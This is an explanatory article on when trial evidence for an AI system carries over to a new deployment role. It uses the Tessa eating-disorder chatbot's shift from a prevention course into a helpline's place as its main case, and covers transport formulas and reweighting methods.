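# Reusing safety and efficacy evidence when an AI system moves to a new role

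## What a deployment role is and what it means to reuse evidence

Researchers tested the chatbot Tessa as a means of preventing eating disorders, and an organisation then offered it to people who already had one. The organisation was relying on evidence from one job to justify another. Reusing evidence in this way is common. *Use of Extrapolation in New Drug Approvals* (2022), a study of decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes extrapolation beyond the trial patients as often necessary, since no set of trials can cover every age group and combination of illnesses. It also warns that approvals sometimes go further than is plausible. Reuse can therefore be reasonable, but judging how much of the old evidence still counts requires saying exactly what has changed.

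A *deployment role* is the job an AI system does. Six things fix it: the users, the task, the outcome people want, the comparator (what the system replaces or competes with), the human oversight, and the version of the system. The *source role* is the one in which researchers gathered the evidence, and the *target role* is the one for which someone now wants to use it. Here are both for a prevention chatbot, with simplified, invented entries:

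| Part of the role | Source role | Target role |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults at risk, without a diagnosis | People with an eating disorder, some in crisis |
| Task | Lead the user through a fixed course of exercises | Reply to whatever the person brings up |
| Outcome | Fewer new cases within a year | The person is safe and finds treatment |
| Comparator | A waiting list | A trained volunteer on the phone |
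| Human oversight | Study staff read the conversations | Nobody reads them unless someone complains |
| System version | The one in the trial | Whichever one is running that day |

For a scan-reading tool, the "Users" row includes both the radiologist who operates it and the patient who lives with the result. This move changes every row, but a change in just one can be enough to matter.

The claim that the chatbot has been "shown to be safe and effective" means very little while the rows are empty. The same chatbot can do better than a waiting list but much worse than a volunteer, and it can be safe while staff read every conversation but unsafe once they stop. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* (Gottfredson, Cook and colleagues, 2015) requires any statement of efficacy to name the intervention, the outcomes, the population, the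 time and the setting. The statement does not have to name the comparator, although the standards do require a control group. Oversight is covered only through the description of who delivers the intervention and with what training.

Even a full set of entries can be ambiguous. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2025) describes two hypothetical trials of the same online programme for depression, with the same entry criteria, waiting list and eight-week questionnaire. One trial stops collecting scores from people who quit and fills the gaps using the scores of people who stayed. The other collects scores from everyone. The first therefore estimates what would happen if nobody quit, while the second estimates what happens when some people do. The paper also notes that the programme is usually only the main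 part of the treatment, which also includes emergency procedures and any medication the trial permits.

For AI, the same point applies to the people around the system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) argues that if a trial finds that AI-assisted diagnosis improves outcomes, the finding supports the combination of model, clinicians and workflow in that trial. The clinicians may have been catching the model's errors.

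Readers of published trials often cannot fill in the six rows. Since 2020 medical researchers have had a reporting checklist, CONSORT-AI, set out in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, whose items include the system's intended use and intended users. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) checked 74 trial reports against it. Nearly all stated the intended use in the title or abstract, but only 23.0% fully reported the version of the system, 28.4% how the researchers fitted it into the trial setting, and 33.8% how people interacted with it in handling the input. These figures are somewhat harsh because a report had to answer every sub-question to count. With credit for partial answers, the last figure rises to 68.7%. Strict scoring does not easily explain why the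 record is thinnest for tools used by the public, such as chatbots. All 23 reports on tools for clinicians explained how the output fed into decisions, but only 6 of 38 on tools for lay people did.

### Validity, efficacy and effectiveness

A study has *internal validity* when its result is right about the people it studied, and *external validity* to the degree that the result holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes outside it. Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, make this exact. Write $Y^1$ for the outcome a person would have with the system and $Y^0$ for the outcome the same person would have with the comparator. A study estimates the average difference among its participants, marked $S=1$:

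$$E(Y^1 - Y^0 \mid S = 1)$$

Someone deciding about a target role wants to know the average effect, $E(Y^1 - Y^0)$, among the people in that role. An estimate is internally valid if it is unbiased for the population the study participants represent, and externally valid if it is also unbiased for the target population. The average effect differs between these populations when they have different mixes of *effect modifiers*, characteristics such as severity of illness on which the size or direction of the effect depends.

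This formula contains all six parts of a role. The average is taken over the users. $Y$ is the outcome, the superscript 1 stands for a particular version doing a particular task under particular oversight, and the superscript 0 is the comparator. A change of users shifts the average but leaves the meaning of the symbols intact, while a change to any other part alters what the symbols stand for. This distinction matters because, as Degtiar and Rose note, bias can come from differences in people, setting, treatment or outcome, yet most of the statistical methods correct only for differences in people and assume that the rest is the same in both places.

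*Efficacy* is performance under trial conditions, and *effectiveness* is performance in ordinary use. *Tempering implementation optimism* (Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) frames them as the questions "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?". Interventions often do worse in ordinary use because trials tend to enrol motivated people with few complications, and researchers make sure everyone delivers the intervention as planned, while ordinary staff are short of time and training. Nilsen and colleagues add that even effectiveness studies often come with extra money, monitoring or incentives that end when the study does.

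The gap between efficacy and effectiveness arises within a single role, so moving a system to a new role is different from moving it from trial to practice or to wider practice. A prevention chatbot could work well in trials and in every school that adopts it, and there would still be no evidence about what it does for someone who is already ill.

### Generalising and transporting

Statisticians distinguish between *generalising* a trial result and *transporting* it, and the distinction is useful for sorting changes of users. Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018) explain it in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*. Investigators set a trial's entry criteria and invite some of the people who meet them, and some of those invited agree to take part. Generalising means applying the result to a target population made up entirely of people who were eligible,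 whether or not they took part. Transporting means applying it to a population that includes at least some people who were not eligible.

The terms "generalising" and "transporting" are used in different ways. Degtiar and Rose call it generalising when the study population is a subset of the target population, and transporting when it lies at least partly outside. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) bases the distinction on the design of the data, using "generalising" when the trial sits inside a sample of the target population and "transporting" when the two samples are separate. On that usage, applying a result to a second clinic with exactly the same sort of patients could count as transporting. For a change of role, the definition from Dahabreh and colleagues is the most helpful because it depends on the trial's list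 of exclusions, which anyone can look up.

Transport also requires that the entry criterion that excluded people make no difference to the outcome once the analyst has accounted for the other recorded characteristics. Geography may meet this condition. If a trial admitted only people from one region, and region is irrelevant given age, illness and the other characteristics, the result can be applied elsewhere. A diagnosis is much less likely to meet it. If the prevention trial turned away everyone with an eating disorder, and having one changes how a person responds to advice about food, the analyst can't use the trial to estimate the effect in people with eating disorders. Reweighting the participants doesn't help, because none of them has an eating disorder.

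### Why safety and efficacy transfer differently

So far "effect" has meant an average benefit. Safety means that harm is absent or rare, and a study that is good evidence of an average benefit can be poor evidence of safety.

Small sample sizes are part of the reason. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 200. If 100 people use it in a study, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will be seriously harmed. The median trial in the review by Ko and colleagues had 100 participants across all arms, including people who never used the system. A trial of that size can detect a decent average improvement but miss the harm.

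The risk of harm also depends on conditions that trials control. Rothwell (2006), in *Factors That Can Affect the External Validity of Randomised Controlled Trials*, explains that strict selection of patients, specialist centres and intensive monitoring usually make risks lower in trials than in routine care, although early trials of a new treatment sometimes enrol the very ill and overstate its risks. Rothwell's example is the blood thinner warfarin. Every trial in patients with a certain irregular heartbeat found a benefit, with far fewer complications than doctors saw in ordinary practice. Two other warfarin trials, both in stroke prevention, enrolled patients whose recorded characteristics were fairly similar apart from heart rhythm. Yet bleeding inside the skull was 19 times as common in one trial as in the other, even after adjustment for the recorded differences, so comparing those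 characteristics would have given little warning of the difference in risk.

Sometimes a treatment's benefit depends on its safety. In a trial of surgery for narrowed neck arteries that had caused no symptoms, the organisers accepted only surgeons with excellent records and at first rejected 40% of applicants. Rothwell attributes the benefit largely to the low operative risk that this selection produced. In case series published over the next five years, operative mortality was eight times as high as in the trial.

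Researchers also look less hard for harm than for benefit. The standards of Gottfredson and colleagues rule out an efficacy claim where there are serious harmful effects on important outcomes, but list measuring side effects only as desirable, so a team can meet the standards without measuring them. In the review by Ko and colleagues, 36.5% of reports fully covered the system's errors or justified leaving them out. "No harms reported" may therefore mean that nobody measured them. A harm found in the source role is more informative, because it is at least a reason to look for the same harm in the target role.

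### Role creep, data drift and function creep

*Role creep* occurs when a system moves into a new role without new evidence for that role, whether someone decided on the move or the way people used the system gradually changed. Two older terms are easily confused with it.

Engineers use the term *data drift* when a system keeps its role but its inputs change, for example because patients get older, slang changes, or a laboratory replaces its equipment. Mukundan and colleagues use the broader term distribution shift, which also covers changes in how inputs relate to outcomes. Monitoring can detect drift by comparing today's inputs with last year's, but it may miss role creep, which can leave the inputs unchanged. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, and then starts using it to decide which scans no radiologist reads. The task and the oversight have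 both changed, but a drift monitor would detect no change because the same scans arrive in the same proportions.

*Function creep* is a term from law and surveillance studies. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that transforms the system without people noticing, and that is open to dispute for that reason. Koops distinguishes it from innovation because people have not properly acknowledged the change as a transformation that calls for discussion. Other writers use the term more loosely. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026) uses it to mean the unintended use of data for another purpose, in this case criminal records in background checks. Both definitions concern legitimacy, or whether anyone agreed to the new use. Role creep concerns evidence, and either can occur without the other. A ministry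 that announces a new use and debates it in public but never tests it has avoided function creep in Koops's sense and committed role creep. If a company quietly tests a new use and then adopts it without telling anyone, that is function creep but not role creep.

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz objects that the usual account treats creep as an exception, even though algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed. This seems right, and even more so for general-purpose language models. But the objection counts against the idea that a system has one proper activity, and the concept of role creep doesn't depend on that idea. If moving to new roles is normal, the fault is the missing evidence rather than the move. *Evidence Drift and Causal Maturation Drift in Pediatric Health Research* (2026) describes nearly the same fault, which it calls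 evidence drift: a finding moves towards a stronger or different claim without an adequate bridge. Role creep differs in that the system moves rather than the claim.

### Two borderline cases

A tool tested at one hospital does not take on a new role just because another hospital buys it, since location is not one of the six parts of a role. The role is the same if the second hospital has similar patients, uses the same version for the same task and towards the same outcome, replaces the same practice, and has the same kind of staff checking the tool's output. The tool may still perform differently there. Mukundan and colleagues cite a study of pneumonia detection from chest X-rays in which performance varied between hospitals, with signs that models could exploit hospital-specific information. That is a failure of external validity within one role, and a reason to check performance locally.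 Often, though, closer inspection shows that some part of the role has changed. If the first hospital had a radiologist on duty overnight and the second has none, the role is new because the oversight is different.

In the other case, which fits the definition less well, a supplier replaces the language model underneath a tool and changes nothing else. The version is one of the six parts of a role, so this counts as a new role, though nobody on the ward would say the job had changed. Keeping the version in the role, rather than treating it as a fact about the system, matters because the evidence belongs to the version in the trial, and a claim that omits the version may describe a product that no longer exists. This is a practical problem, since half of the reports that Ko and colleagues reviewed concerned off-the-shelf commercial applications, which a third party controls and may alter.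 Mukundan and colleagues list a new model, along with a new patient population and a new workflow, among the changes that should trigger revalidation.

Because the definition of a role includes the system's version, every minor patch technically creates a new role, and no one can sensibly repeat a trial for each. Comparing the six parts of the definition shows where the source and target roles differ, but not how much each difference matters. That depends on which part has changed and what people know about its effect on benefit and harm.

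## The Tessa chatbot: from preventing eating disorders to a helpline's place

The chatbot Tessa delivered a prevention course when it launched in February 2022, but by the time it was withdrawn in May 2023 it was standing in for a helpline, and almost every part of its role had changed. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis, Stanford and other universities had built it to deliver Body Positive, a course for young women at risk of an eating disorder. The course came from an older online programme in which human moderators encouraged participants. Moderators improved the results but cost too much for wide use, so the team tried a chatbot instead.

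### What the trial found

The main evidence is a trial led by the psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021). Her team randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. The two main measures were risk factors: concern about weight and shape, and *thin-ideal internalisation*, which is how far a woman has come to believe that she ought to be thin.

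Concern about weight and shape fell further in the chatbot group, with *d* = −0.20 at three months and −0.19 at six. Here *d* is the difference between the groups' average changes divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person, and a negative value means a larger fall in the chatbot group. These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve and the groups started level, the average woman in the chatbot group ended up less concerned than about 58% of the waiting list, compared with 50% if the chatbot had no effect. The *p*-values, .03 and .04, are a little below the usual cut-off of .05.

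Changes in thin-ideal internalisation, depression and anxiety did not differ between the groups. Overall eating-disorder symptoms improved more with the chatbot at three months (*d* = −0.29), but this advantage was gone by six months.

The odds of remaining free of a clinical eating disorder were 2.37 times as high in the chatbot group as on the waiting list at three months, and 2.13 times as high at six. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the number of women helped depends on how many would have stayed well without the chatbot. If 80% of the waiting list stayed well, an odds ratio of 2.37 would put the chatbot group at about 90%. If 95% did, the figure would be about 98%. The 95% confidence interval at three months runs from 1.37 to 4.11, which in the 80% case corresponds to between 85% and 94% of the chatbot group staying well. The researchers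 wrote only that the chatbot "may" reduce the onset of eating disorders.

All of these comparisons are with women who got nothing for six months. Evelyn Attia, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told the medical news site MDedge at the time that this made it hard to know how the chatbot compared with other interventions.

### The people the researchers turned away

*The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the same team refined Tessa. The chatbot received 52,129 comments from 2,409 people between September 2019 and May 2020, and the researchers read the transcripts at least once a month to look for bad replies.

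Most of the trouble came from answers that the scriptwriters had not expected. The script praised users after an exercise largely regardless of what they had typed. One user wrote that she had felt best about her body when she was underweight and could see her bones, and Tessa congratulated her on recognising a moment of confidence. When Tessa asked another user for a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and Tessa replied "pat yourself on the back". The team then replaced most of the praise with neutral wording. The new reply to "Don't eat" thanked the user for thinking about the question. It no longer endorsed the goal but, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge, it didn't address it either.

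From March 2020 onwards, the team reviewed another 26,305 lines of user comments and found only a few minor errors. This is only partly reassuring, because the reviewers had no fixed criteria for a bad reply and nobody checked whether they agreed with one another.

Tessa was also poor at answering questions. When a user asked how to apply a piece of advice, it replied that it didn't know yet and repeated its previous prompt. This is irritating in a course with a fixed order, but on a helpline it would be a failure at the main task, which is answering the questions people bring.

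The team's screening matters even more for the later move. The researchers admitted at-risk women aged 18 to 30 and turned away anyone who screened positive for a clinical eating disorder or a subclinical one, meaning symptoms short of a full diagnosis. They had not designed Tessa for those people, and instead gave them details of a treatment database and a helpline, both run by the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the American non-profit that had helped to fund Tessa.

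The trial almost certainly used the same exclusion for clinical disorders, since one of its outcomes was *remaining* nonclinical, which requires starting without a clinical disorder. It likely excluded subclinical disorders too, since the same ten researchers wrote both papers, and Chan and colleagues say that they designed Body Positive to be tested in that trial. If so, the trial included nobody known to have an eating disorder, and no analysis of its data could show how people with one would respond.

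Some people with eating disorders probably talked to Tessa during its development. Chan and colleagues describe screening for only 210 users. The other 2,199 came through social media, some of them anonymously. Screening could also have missed some people, because the questionnaire detects about 90% of those with anorexia but only 55% of those with purging disorder. Nobody identified the users with eating disorders or followed them up, so there is no way to tell from their conversations whether the chatbot helped or harmed them.

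### From the launch to the withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022. Accounts differ on whom it was for. Shortly before the launch, Fitzsimmons-Craft told MDedge that NEDA would offer it to people who screened positive for an eating disorder as well as to those at high risk. According to The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023), NEDA offered it to at-risk visitors but not to people deemed to have a disorder. If the first account is right, Tessa's users had already changed at launch, more than a year before the helpline closed.

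Later in 2022, Cass (formerly X2AI), the company that ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge, added a generative question-and-answer feature to its chatbots. Tessa had previously chosen among prewritten replies, but the new feature allowed it to compose its own.

Complaints began in October 2022, when NEDA passed on screenshots from Monika Ostroff, the head of another eating-disorder organisation, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Tessa had advised her to choose "healthy" snacks such as fruit over "unhealthy" ones such as crisps, a distinction Ostroff regards as diet culture. The text was quickly removed. According to Cass, NEDA reported a second reply that broke its guidelines in early 2023, this time from the generative feature.

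On a call on 31 March 2023, NEDA told its helpline staff that they would lose their jobs, four days after they formally notified it that they had unionized. NPR's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* (2023) quotes a recording of the call, in which the chair of the board spoke of winding down the helpline "with a transition to Tessa" around 1 June. Nearly 70,000 people had used the helpline in the previous year. Contacts had more than doubled since before the pandemic, and many people were suicidal, suffering abuse or in a medical emergency. NEDA denied that the closure was related to the union. Its managers said that volunteers had no crisis training, that legal liability was growing, and that 46% of people making first contact got no immediate response and some waited 6 to 11 days.

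After NPR broadcast the story on 24 May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder since childhood, tried the chatbot. Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?* reports that she mentioned her disorder when she asked whether she could lose weight safely without engaging it. Tessa said yes and recommended eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. It also suggested tracking calories and weighing herself daily, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023). Doctors told the newspaper that such advice could be generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but was wrong for someone with a disorder such as anorexia.

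Maxwell said that NEDA officials first called her claims a lie on social media, then deleted the post after she sent screenshots (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot*). The psychologist Alexis Conason also tried the chatbot and got similar advice. NEDA took Tessa down on 30 May.

### Who says what about the cause

NEDA and Cass disagree about the upgrade. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. She told TheWrap, in *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, that the arrangement left "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said that NEDA's contract covered the change. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the contract. Both accounts imply that nobody at NEDA compared the running software with the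 software in the trial.

The source of the snack advice is less clear. Rauws attributed it to prewritten text, which would mean that the generative feature was not the only source of bad advice. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Michigan Public that her team had not written it and that it was not in their original programme. If both are right, someone added to the script after the researchers finished with it, and Tessa differed from the tested version in its script as well as its generative feature.

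Thompson also denied that Tessa replaced the helpline. On 7 June she said that NEDA had made "two separate decisions", which people had then conflated. This is hard to reconcile with the recorded call and with her own email to volunteers on 31 March, which described "the changes from the Helpline to Tessa" as an evolution. NEDA may well have closed the helpline for other reasons, but it told its staff and volunteers that Tessa would come next, and people looking for the helpline would have found the chatbot.

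NEDA's figures after the withdrawal made the problem look small. Thompson told The Wall Street Journal that people had exchanged 25,000 messages with Tessa over the holiday weekend, of which Cass judged about 25 to be unhealthy. That is one message in 1,000, but if a conversation has 20 messages and the unhealthy ones occur at random, about one user in 50 would see one. Many of that weekend's visitors were testing the chatbot with questions about weight loss, so neither rate applies to helpline callers. Thompson also said that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaints to NEDA, although NEDA had forwarded Ostroff's complaint the previous October.

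### What changed

The table compares Tessa as the researchers tested it with Tessa as visitors to NEDA's website used it at the end of May 2023.

| Part of the role | As researchers tested it | In the helpline's place |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Young women who screened as at high risk | Anyone looking for help, including people with an eating disorder and children |
| Task | Lead the user through eight scripted conversations in a set order | Offer the same course and answer whatever visitors asked |
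| Outcome | Less concern about weight and shape; no clinical disorder within six months | The person gets sound information and finds treatment or crisis help |
| Comparator | A waiting list | Trained volunteers and staff, often after a delay |
| Human oversight | Researchers read transcripts every month during development | Cass corrected replies when someone complained |
| System version | Prewritten replies, with software to detect a message's tone | Prewritten replies plus generated answers |

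Two of these rows are open to argument. Rauws told The Wall Street Journal that Cass could fix a flaw within an hour of a user pointing it out, but that is a response to complaints. Cass may also have read transcripts routinely, as Chan and colleagues had advised even for a finished chatbot, but neither Cass nor NEDA said so. If NEDA would have closed the helpline anyway, the alternative to Tessa in June 2023 was no service from NEDA, which makes the waiting list a better comparator. But anyone deciding whether to close the helpline needed a comparison between Tessa and the helpline's staff, which no one had made.

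### A changed role and a changed system

Cass changed Tessa's software, while NEDA moved the chatbot from preventing eating disorders to taking a helpline's place. It helps to consider these failures separately, because fixing one would not fix the other.

Even if Cass had never changed the software, NEDA would still have pointed helpline callers to a chatbot that researchers had tested on women without an eating disorder. Before the dieting advice came to light, Fitzsimmons-Craft herself told NPR that Tessa was not an open-ended tool offering a listening ear in the way the helpline perhaps had. She also said that it couldn't go off the rails, because its replies were all prewritten. Prewritten replies do rule out novel advice, but they can still cause harm, since Tessa's congratulations on being underweight were also prewritten.

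Even if NEDA had kept the helpline and offered Tessa only to women at risk, the trial's evidence would not have carried over to the upgraded chatbot. Tips on calorie deficits also undermine a course meant to make women worry less about their weight. Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warn against assuming that results from a rule-based chatbot hold for a generative one. They also doubt that Tessa was ever truly rule-based, because the tested version used a proprietary algorithm to judge whether a message was positive or negative. Chan and colleagues had described Tessa as a hybrid.

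After NEDA withdrew Tessa, a spokesperson told Upworthy Science that the chatbot would return once the association was confident that it would run on rules, as designed. NEDA also planned to revalidate all the content with the researchers. These steps would have repaired the system but would not have shown whether a prevention course helps someone who is already ill.

The case leaves that question open because nobody measured what happened to helpline callers who used the tested version, or measured outcomes for the upgraded version in any group. The public complaints came from an advocate and from professionals who were trying the chatbot out. They show what Tessa could tell a person with an eating disorder, but not how often it did so or what followed. The original Tessa might have helped callers, but NEDA had no evidence either way when it told its staff about the transition.

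### Chatbots tested on people who already have an eating disorder

Later trials have begun to provide evidence of this kind. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues (2025) tested a rule-based chatbot called ED ESSI on 60 people waiting for eating-disorder treatment at Australian clinics. Half had a single 30-minute session with the chatbot, which asked about their symptoms and explained the effects of starvation, what keeps eating disorders going, and why regular eating helps. The other half received web pages on the same topics, which is roughly what patients on a waiting list usually get.

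On a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, the chatbot group's average fell from 4.0 to 3.5 after one month and 3.1 after three. The other group's average fell from 4.0 to 3.9 and then 3.7. The one-month comparison is more informative because about half of each group had started treatment by then (15 and 14 people). By three months, 28 of the 30 chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the 30 others, so treatment may explain part of the gap at three months.

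That difference in starting treatment, 93% against 70%, could be the chatbot's most valuable effect, but it amounts to only seven people. Everyone had been offered an appointment, and all nine people in the comparison group who had not started treatment gave money as a reason, so chance differences in income may have contributed. Four of the nine also doubted their ability to recover, which a chatbot could plausibly influence. The paper's abstract lists depression among the symptoms that improved more with the chatbot, but its detailed results show no significant difference in depression between the groups (*p* = .251). Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms.

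Even so, evidence from 60 people with a diagnosis is more useful for planning a waiting-list service than evidence from 700 people without one. It is much less useful for a helpline, because Sharp and colleagues excluded anyone at high medical or psychiatric risk, and the chatbot's risk alert went off only once, by accident according to the participant.

A second trial tested whether a chatbot could get people into care, a task closer to a helpline's. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use*, recruited 205 people who had screened positive for an eating disorder and were not in treatment. They randomly varied which of four components each person's chatbot included: education about eating disorders, motivational interviewing (a style of conversation that draws out a person's own reasons to change), personalised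 recommendations of services, and repeated check-ins. Only the check-ins made people more likely to use mental health services. Education had no effect on any measured outcome. Motivational interviewing made people rate the chatbot as more helpful, but their readiness to change declined more than it did without that component. Choosing components by user ratings would therefore have kept one that may work against the chatbot's purpose.

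Washington University now runs separate trials for prevention and treatment. *Adolescent Chatbot (EMBody)*, a trial registration, describes a plan to adapt the team's prevention chatbot for 13- to 17-year-olds and compare it with a waiting list in 400 of them, rather than assume that results from adults carry over. That trial excludes anyone with a clinical or subclinical eating disorder. *Eating Disorder Chatbot Optimization* covers a treatment chatbot for 800 adults who have such a disorder, and it excludes people who are only at risk. The treatment trial also excludes people with anorexia and people at high risk of suicide, but a helpline has to be ready to answer both groups.

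## When the people change: moving a trial result to a new population

If only the users differ between the source and target roles, statisticians can sometimes calculate a system's effect in the target role from the original trial and records of what the new users are like, without outcome data for those users. The task, outcome, comparator, oversight and version must all stay the same, which is rare.

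### The transport formula

Dahabreh and colleagues set out the calculation like this:

$$E[Y^a \mid S=0] = E\big[\,E[Y \mid X,\, S=1,\, A=a]\;\big|\;S=0\,\big]$$

As before, $E$ means an average, $Y$ is the outcome and $S$ is 1 for trial participants. Here $S$ is 0 for people in the target population. $A$ is the option a participant received in the trial, and $a$ is a particular option, either 1 for the system or 0 for the comparator, so $Y^a$ can be $Y^1$ or $Y^0$. $X$ is the characteristics recorded at the start, such as age and severity of illness, and the vertical bar means "among people with".

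The left side is the average outcome if everyone in the target population received option $a$, which nobody has observed. On the right side, the inner average is the average outcome among trial participants who received option $a$ and had characteristics $X$. The outer average weights those averages by how common each set of characteristics is in the target population. Calculating this for the system and the comparator, then subtracting, gives the effect in the target population.

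The formula holds under five conditions:

1. *Consistency.* Each option is the same thing in both places, and being in a trial doesn't itself change the outcome.
2. *Comparable arms.* Within the trial, people who received the system and people who received the comparator would have done equally well, on average, under the same option.
3. *A chance of each option.* Every kind of participant could have ended up in either arm.
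4. *Comparable populations.* A trial participant and a target user with the same $X$ would have the same average outcome under the same option.
5. *Overlap.* Every kind of person in the target population had some chance of being in the trial.

Randomisation makes the trial arms comparable and gives each participant a chance of receiving each option, as *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues, 2019) points out, but it doesn't secure the other three conditions.

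Consistency can fail because people in a trial may get support that they wouldn't get outside it. *Transporting results from a trial to an external target population* (2025) compares two medications for opioid addiction, buprenorphine-naloxone and extended-release naltrexone, and considers the possibility that trial activities helped people keep taking them. The estimated advantage of buprenorphine-naloxone in preventing relapse grew by 3 to 6 percentage points under the assumption that adherence to both would be worse outside the trial. Correcting for trial support can therefore increase a treatment's estimated advantage as well as reduce it. In a chatbot trial, reminders from study staff could similarly help people keep using the chatbot.

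An analyst can partly check overlap by reading the trial's list of exclusions. The condition that the populations are comparable is the hardest to defend, because testing it would require outcomes from the target population, which the calculation is meant to do without.

### Modelling outcomes and reweighting participants

Suppose a trial of a support chatbot enrolled 70% mild users and 30% moderate users. Compared with the control group, mild users gained 3 points on a wellbeing scale and moderate users gained 1, so the average gain was 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.4. A clinic whose users are 40% mild and 60% moderate wants to know what average gain to expect.

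One method is to model outcomes. The analyst uses the trial to predict the gain for each kind of person, then averages these predictions over the clinic's users: 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

The alternative is to reweight participants. Mild users are 70% of the trial but 40% of the clinic, so each mild participant counts as 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57 of a person. Each moderate participant counts as 0.6/0.3, or two people. The weighted average is again 1.8.

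The two methods agree exactly here because there are only two groups. With a dozen characteristics, the analyst needs a statistical model, either of outcomes or of who takes part in trials, and the answer will be wrong if the model is wrong. *Doubly robust* methods combine both models and give the right answer if either one is right.

Dahabreh and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. When about 200 people from a cohort of 2,000 took part in the trial, the unadjusted trial average overstated an effect of about 0.9 by 0.77. Both methods removed most or all of this bias, but reweighting was much less stable, with a variance of 1.13 even in its better version, against 0.08 for outcome modelling. Reweighting can be unstable because a few participants with very large weights can dominate the result. However, the simulations favoured outcome modelling because the analysts' models had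 the correct form.

The same researchers applied the methods to a trial of heart surgery in which 780 of 2,099 eligible patients agreed to randomisation. Surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by 3.0 percentage points in the trial and by an estimated 1.3 to 1.9 points among those who had declined. All the confidence intervals include zero, so the difference may be noise. Because the two groups had similar recorded characteristics, the adjustment was fairly safe but had little to correct.

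### When the trial left a group out

Now suppose that the target role is a helpline whose users are 20% mild, 30% moderate and 50% severe, and that the trial had no severe users. The groups in the trial contribute 0.2 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9 points to the helpline's average. The rest depends on the unknown effect on severe users:

$$\text{average effect} = 0.9 + 0.5 \times (\text{effect on severe users})$$

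| What the analyst does | Effect on severe users | Average on the helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Reuses the trial average | 3, by implication | 2.4 |
| Leaves severe users out and rescales | 1.8, by implication | 1.8 |
| Assumes they respond like moderate users | 1 | 1.4 |
| Continues the trend from mild to moderate | −1 | 0.4 |
| Allows anything from −4 to +4 | −4 to +4 | −1.1 to 2.9 |

The trial data fit every row equally well. Reusing the trial average means assuming that severe users gain as much as mild users, even though moderate users gained only a third as much.

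Statistical software may give no warning of this. An outcome model that treats severity as a number will continue the trend beyond the data and report 0.4 like any other estimate. Reweighting can't give severe participants more weight because the trial had none, so with weights that add up to one it returns 1.8, which is the estimate for the other half of the users.

The average turns negative once severe users lose more than 1.8 points. That is a poor safety threshold because if severe users lose 1 point, the average is still positive but half of the helpline's users are worse off.

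A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't narrow the range. With 100,000 mild and moderate participants, the estimated gains of 3 and 1 would be almost exact, but the range would still run from −1.1 to 2.9. Its width is the share of severe users (0.5) multiplied by the width of the assumed range (8), neither of which depends on the trial's size. A larger trial would help if severe users had been eligible but rare, because it would eventually include enough of them. When the entry criteria rule a group out, as those for Tessa did, *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* gives two options, which are to add assumptions or narrow the target population.

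New data on the missing group are much more useful. Suppose researchers randomise 100 severe users, half to each arm, and scores have a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on severe users would extend about 1.6 points either side of the estimate. If we ignore the small uncertainty about the other groups, the range for the helpline's average would shrink from 4 points to about 1.6.

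### How selective medical trials are

Rothwell cites a 1984 review of 41 trials by the US National Institutes of Health with an average exclusion rate of 73%, though that figure may not describe current trials. He also cites a stroke trial whose criteria ruled out 96% of the patients who reached hospital in time for treatment. Of 214 drug trials in heart attack patients, over 60% excluded people over 75, although more than half of heart attacks occur in that age group. Such high exclusion rates are avoidable. A large Italian trial of clot-dissolving drugs recruited 90% of patients who arrived within 12 hours with a definite diagnosis and no medical reason against treatment.

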